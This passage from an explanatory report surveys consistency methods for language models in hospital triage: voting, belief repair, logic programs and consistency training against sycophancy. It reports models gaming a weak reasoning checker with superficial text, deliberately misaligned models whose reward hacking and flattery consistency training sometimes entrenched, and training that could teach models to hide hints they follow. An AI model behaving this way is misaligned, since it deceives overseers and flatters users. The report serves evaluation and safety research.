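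Voting strengthens whatever tendency the model already has, so it raises accuracy on questions the model usually gets right and lowers it on those it usually gets wrong. It has no effect where the model gives the same answer every time, just as averaging in the Hot Mess study removed variance but left bias unchanged.

An alternative is to sample several answers and keep the one in which the model has most confidence. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, prove when this works. If the share of bad answers at each confidence score never rises as the score rises, choosing the highest-scoring of k answers can't increase the overall share of bad ones, and a larger k does at least as well. If the share at each score never falls as the score rises, choosing this way can't reduce the overall share, and a larger k does no better. In their experiments, the share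 mostly changed little with the score, so choosing by score could make little difference. A hospital can use past cases to plot the share of bad answers against confidence before it pays for extra samples.

Voting also treats each question separately. The most common answers to three questions can still contradict each other.

### Revising the weakest of several clashing answers

Suppose a man has hit his head, and the protocol makes such patients urgent if they take a blood thinner. The assistant answers three questions about him in separate queries:

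| Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|
| He takes warfarin | 90% |
| Warfarin is a blood thinner | 98% |
| He doesn't take a blood thinner | 60% |

These can't all be true. A repair program looks for the consistent combination with the highest joint probability, treating the three confidences as independent:

- change the first answer: 0.10 × 0.98 × 0.60 = 0.059
- change the second: 0.90 × 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.011
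- change the third: 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.40 = 0.353

Changing more than one answer scores lower than 0.353, so the program reverses the third answer and the man becomes urgent.

Nora Kassner and colleagues built an early system of this kind, BeliefBank, in 2021. It stored a model's yes/no answers about animals and plants, and a solver reversed the answers that clashed most with the rest. The researchers had to supply the rules that linked the answers. In 2022 Eric Mitchell and colleagues avoided this in ConCoRD by using a second model to judge whether one sentence implied or contradicted another. In their example, a model answered that a sparrow is a bird and that birds have feet, but denied that a sparrow has feet.

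Kassner and colleagues followed up in 2023 with REFLEX, in which the language model itself generates the statements that would support or undermine each answer. REFLEX raised consistency by 8 to 11 percentage points with no loss of accuracy. Later work corrected inconsistencies during training. Pres and colleagues cite a 2024 method, deductive closure training, in which a model works out what its statements imply and then trains on a consistent set.

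These later systems need less human labour, but they can get the linking rules wrong. For example, many people call aspirin a blood thinner, while in a protocol the term may cover only drugs such as warfarin. A model that labelled "he takes aspirin" as contradicting "he doesn't take a blood thinner" could change a correct answer to a wrong one.

Repair also depends on the wrong answer being the one the model is least confident in. If the man stopped taking warfarin last month and the assistant relied on an old prescription, the program would reverse the only correct statement about him. Potash's results suggest that this is a real risk, because models differed in which of two clashing estimates was closer to the truth. For a hospital, finding the clash is therefore more useful than repairing it automatically, since a nurse can ask the man what he takes.

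### Letting a program apply the rules

The hospital could instead use the model only to read the note and record a few facts, and have an ordinary program apply the protocol to them. Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, recommend an open-source program called s(CASP), which handles rules with exceptions. In their example, something flies if it is a bird and nothing shows it to be abnormal, and penguins are abnormal. Two triage rules could have the same form:

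- a patient is urgent if they are under three months old, have a fever and are not an exception
- a patient is an exception if the fever is mild and they had a vaccination the day before

The program applies these rules the same way to every patient, however many other rules the protocol contains. It works backwards from the question of whether the patient is urgent. Its record of these steps is the explanation, so the explanation must be faithful to the program's part of the decision. Tudor and colleagues list several uses for this approach, including a system that advises doctors treating chronic heart failure and chatbots in which a language model translates sentences into logic and back.

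They also argue that language models only match patterns and don't really reason. The case for the method doesn't depend on that claim, because even a model that reasons well may interpret the same rule in two different ways.

Inconsistency can still enter when the model translates notes into facts for the program. If one note describes a baby as "hot to the touch" and another describes the same baby as "warm", the model might record a fever from the first and none from the second. The program would then give two different labels, even though it worked correctly. Small error rates also add up. If a model records each fact correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all four facts about a patient right only 92% of the time.

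Missing information is more dangerous. Logic programs distinguish having no evidence that something is true from having evidence that it is false, but English uses "not" for both. If a translated rule uses the first kind of "not", a man with a head injury counts as not taking a blood thinner whenever his note doesn't list one. The rule should require a record that someone asked him, and send him to the nurse if there is no record.

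Whoever translates the protocol can also leave out an exception, and the program will then mislabel every patient the exception applies to. Some criteria, such as "looks unwell", have no definition to translate. Clinicians should read the translated rules once, line by line. The tester should then run the paraphrase test on the facts the model records, because any remaining sensitivity to wording must come from how the model records them.

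### Scoring answers together

Training can address contradictions in the model itself. Pres and colleagues propose a function, φ, that scores a set of answers together, and they add it to the usual objective L with a weight λ:

- maximise L + λ × average of φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)

In the simplest version, φ is 0 if the answers are related in the required way and −1 if they aren't. The two prompts about MSG differ only in what the user believes, so their answers should mean the same thing.

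To see how the formula works, suppose raters give 1.0 to an answer that agrees with the user, 0.8 to one that politely corrects the user and 0.85 to one that avoids the question. Let L be the average rating and λ be 0.5. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Answers to the two users | L | φ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with both | 1.00 | −1 | 0.50 |
| Tells both that MSG is safe | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
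| Tells both that MSG is harmful | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Tells both that it depends | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |

Under ordinary training, agreeing with both users ranks first. With the extra term, it ranks first only if λ is below 0.1. But φ is the same for a model that is consistently right and one that is consistently wrong, so L has to distinguish them. If raters scored the evasive answer slightly higher, at 0.95, that answer would rank first.

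The answers don't have to be identical to be consistent. In Pres and colleagues' example of a consistent pair, the model warns one user against eating too much MSG and tells another that research shows it is safe. Checking consistency therefore requires comparing meanings, and the researchers suggest using a language model to do this. They concede that critics may think this only moves the difficulty into specifying φ, but reply that recognising a contradiction is much easier than writing consistent answers. This is plausible for two short replies about MSG, but less so for a long protocol, given how poorly judge models handled sets of rules.

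The same scheme can cover a model's descriptions of itself. If a model predicts that it would refuse one request but not another, φ can compare the prediction with what the model does. Training could then change either the prediction or the behaviour.

Pres and colleagues hope that this kind of training would teach models to be consistent in general, much as training on some instructions teaches a model to follow others. Their paper is a proposal, so the evidence comes from methods that train for one relation at a time.

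### Training on a single relation

Rodriguez and colleagues trained models to rank answers in the same order as the models' own checks. For each prompt, their method takes two answers, one of which the model's check rates clearly higher. If s is the adjusted score described earlier, which corrects for how common an answer is, then:

- loss = −log σ(s(higher-rated answer) − s(lower-rated answer)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

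The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and falls to 0.05 when the higher-rated answer is ahead by 3. The method also trains on some answers that the researchers labelled right or wrong, so it doesn't rely on consistency alone.

On Python exercises, the correlation between a Gemma model's scores and its checks rose from 0.22 to 0.76, and the chance that it scored a correct program above an incorrect one rose from 73% to 94%. The checks didn't get worse, so worse checks can't explain the closer agreement. But on the same exercises with a Qwen model, ordinary training on the labelled answers did better, at 94% against 89%. Rodriguez and colleagues also scored fixed sets of answers and didn't show that the answer a model would give had improved.

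Paraphrases are another source of training data. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but cause another model to answer it wrongly. They then trained Qwen3-8B on these paraphrases and tested it on up to eight rewordings of each new question. The table shows the results for simple factual questions, with DeepSeek-V3 writing the test paraphrases.

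| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of paraphrases answered correctly | 21.6% | 26.3% |
| Questions right under every paraphrase | 5.7% | 18.3% |
| Questions right under at least one paraphrase | 42.0% | 36.0% |

The share of questions that the model always got right more than tripled. Most of this came from steadier answers, since accuracy on single paraphrases rose by less than five points. The model also began to miss some questions that it had previously got right only under certain wordings, and it still got nearly three-quarters of the paraphrases wrong. The comparison is with the model before any extra training, so it doesn't show whether training on difficult paraphrases works better than training on ordinary ones.

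Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CLARITY*, rewarded agreement between a model's reasoning and its answer. They had found that ordinary reinforcement learning on multiple-choice law questions doubled accuracy but raised the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the chosen option from 7% to 31%. In their method, a small checker model reads the reasoning, lists the options the reasoning supports and penalises the response if they don't match the answer.

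| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Answer right (law / medicine) | Reasoning agrees with answer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% / 49% | 92% / 89% | 29% / 43% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 59% / 64% | 69% / 81% | 45% / 58% |
| CLARITY | 56% / 66% | 94% / 90% | 54% / 63% |

CLARITY restored the lost agreement but lowered accuracy by about two points in law, with no loss in medicine. The method also rewards correct answers and recombines easy questions into harder ones, so the improvement does not come from "reasoning consistency alone", as the paper's subtitle says. Recombining questions produced about half of the improvement in the "both" column on its own. Lawyers and doctors who read 50 responses in each field preferred CLARITY's only slightly, rating them 3.5 out of 5 for correctness on average, against 3.3.

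The checker's quality mattered a great deal. A checker with 7 billion parameters detected 94% of the contradictions, while one with 1.5 billion detected 40%. With the weaker checker, the trained model learned to write short, superficial reasoning that passed easily. This also happened with the stronger checker when the researchers skipped a first stage that taught the model to discuss each option separately. Rewarding agreement can therefore make reasoning less informative, and doesn't make it faithful.

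### Training against flattery

Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with the user sycophancy. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, treat it as a consistency problem. They ask a model a plain question and record its answer, y₀. They then add a hint, such as a remark that the user likes option A, and train the model to give y₀ anyway:

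- loss = −log p(y₀ | question with the hint)

When the two answers clash, this method always trains the model towards the one it gave without the hint, and it needs no answer key. A second version trains the model's internal activity instead of its answer, so that its activity while reading the hinted question matches its activity on the plain one.

The researchers tried both versions on Gemini 2.5 Flash and four Gemma models. Both versions made the models resist wrong suggestions more often, by about the same amount, and neither lowered scores on ordinary exam questions. Before any training, the researchers had tested the idea behind the second version on a small Gemma model. They took the internal activity produced by the plain question and copied it into the model as it read the same question with a hint. This raised the rate at which the model resisted the hint from 49% to 86%.

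Later methods change what has to match. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses a teacher that is given the plain question and a student that is given the question with the hint. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the suggested option about as often with the hint as without it. This doesn't constrain what the model writes, whereas training it to reproduce a text that never mentions the hint could also teach it to leave out hints that it follows.

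*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four such methods on two small open models. All four reduced the influence of wrong hints. On the Gemma model, two removed at least three-quarters of it and the other two about half. But correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Before training, when a model got a question wrong without a hint, it followed a correct hint more than half of the time. After training, it did so far less often.

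Whether this is a fault depends on who gives the hints. The hints in the study came with no evidence, and a model that can't answer the question itself has no obvious way to tell a good hint from a bad one. Ignoring both is sensible if users are usually guessing, but a triage nurse has seen the patient. Suppose she and the assistant disagree about 100 patients and she is right about 60. An assistant that always ignored her opinion would be right about only 40. The hospital would do better to ask nurses what they observed, such as that a patient is grey and sweating, and require the assistant to take it into account.

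### How training for consistency goes wrong

A model can avoid contradicting itself by giving noncommittal answers. Pres and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend training for helpfulness at the same time. A model that described every patient as "in need of clinical assessment" would be consistent but useless. Favouring one answer can also raise consistency scores. After rate-matching training, the Gemma model in the study by Gupta and colleagues chose option D on 54% of questions without a hint, which made it look better at resisting hints for the other options. A Qwen model trained as a judge became consistent mostly by finding violations everywhere. To detect this, testers should compare how often the model gives each label, and how often it abstains, before and after training. A large shift towards one label is a warning sign even if every consistency score has improved.

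Two answers can also come to agree on an error. Africa and Mani deliberately trained 108 open models to misbehave, then applied seven consistency methods to them. The table shows the average percentage-point change in the rate of each fault for the two methods that Irpan and colleagues had used against flattery.

| Fault | Matching internal activity | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
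| Broad misbehaviour after narrow training | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Reliance on misleading patterns in the data | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Flattery | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The methods that had reduced flattery in ordinary models increased it in these. Africa and Mani explain that these models already flattered users when answering plain prompts, so the training copied the fault instead of removing it. That explanation can't be complete, because their example of a plain prompt is a sum, which contains no opinion to flatter. They also suggest that consistency training strengthens behaviour that stays stable when the prompt changes, such as flattery, and weakens erratic behaviour, such as reward hacking. Across all seven methods, only a quarter of the runs reduced flattery. The increase was large in models that hadn't been trained as assistants and close to zero in those that had, so a hospital's supplier is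 less likely to see an increase.

To check for shared errors, the tester can sort pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither is right, as Jiang and Zhai did. Suppose that before training both answers are right in 70% of pairs, both are wrong in 10% and only one is right in 20%, and that after training the shares are 75%, 20% and 5%. Consistency has risen from 80% to 95%, but accuracy has fallen from 80% to 77.5%, because the share of pairs with two errors has grown by ten percentage points and the share with two right answers by only five. A tester who looked only at self-consistency scores would miss the drop in accuracy. Among the models that Mancoridis and Hitzig tested, the more consistent ones repeated more clinical mistakes.

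Training on pairs that should get the same label can also make an assistant ignore differences that matter. If the training data includes the same fever in many differently worded notes, the assistant may learn to ignore the rest of the note, including that the patient is three weeks old. Every paraphrase test would still show an improvement, so the tester also needs an equal number of pairs in which one changed detail should change the label, with the correct labels from clinicians. Gupta and colleagues similarly recommend testing correct hints as well as wrong ones. They also tried changing the training targets to account for whether the hint was right, but this mostly weakened the training's effect.

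Finally, an improvement may not extend beyond the relation that the model trained on. In Gupta and colleagues' study, every hint in the training data came before the question. When the same hints came at the very end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of their influence, and a third method made the Llama model follow them more than it had originally. Five other kinds of hint also kept more of their influence than the trained kind. Howe and Wingate's experiments suggest a possible reason, since their models could learn a link between two forms without using it elsewhere.

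Some gains carried over to new tests. The Qwen model trained on difficult paraphrases also improved on a second set of factual questions and on paraphrases written by other models. CLARITY kept most of its advantage when the researchers asked about each option separately or mixed options from different questions. However, these tests required the same relation as the training did.

The supplier should leave at least one whole type of test out of the training data to find out whether a gain is more general. If the assistant trains on reworded notes and reordered symptoms, the hospital can test it on negated questions, on records that end with a colleague's opinion, and on each rule both alone and within the full protocol. The hospital should also repeat its ordinary safety tests after training. Africa and Mani gave their models a standard set of harmful requests, and in 489 of 494 runs the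 models complied more after consistency training than before.
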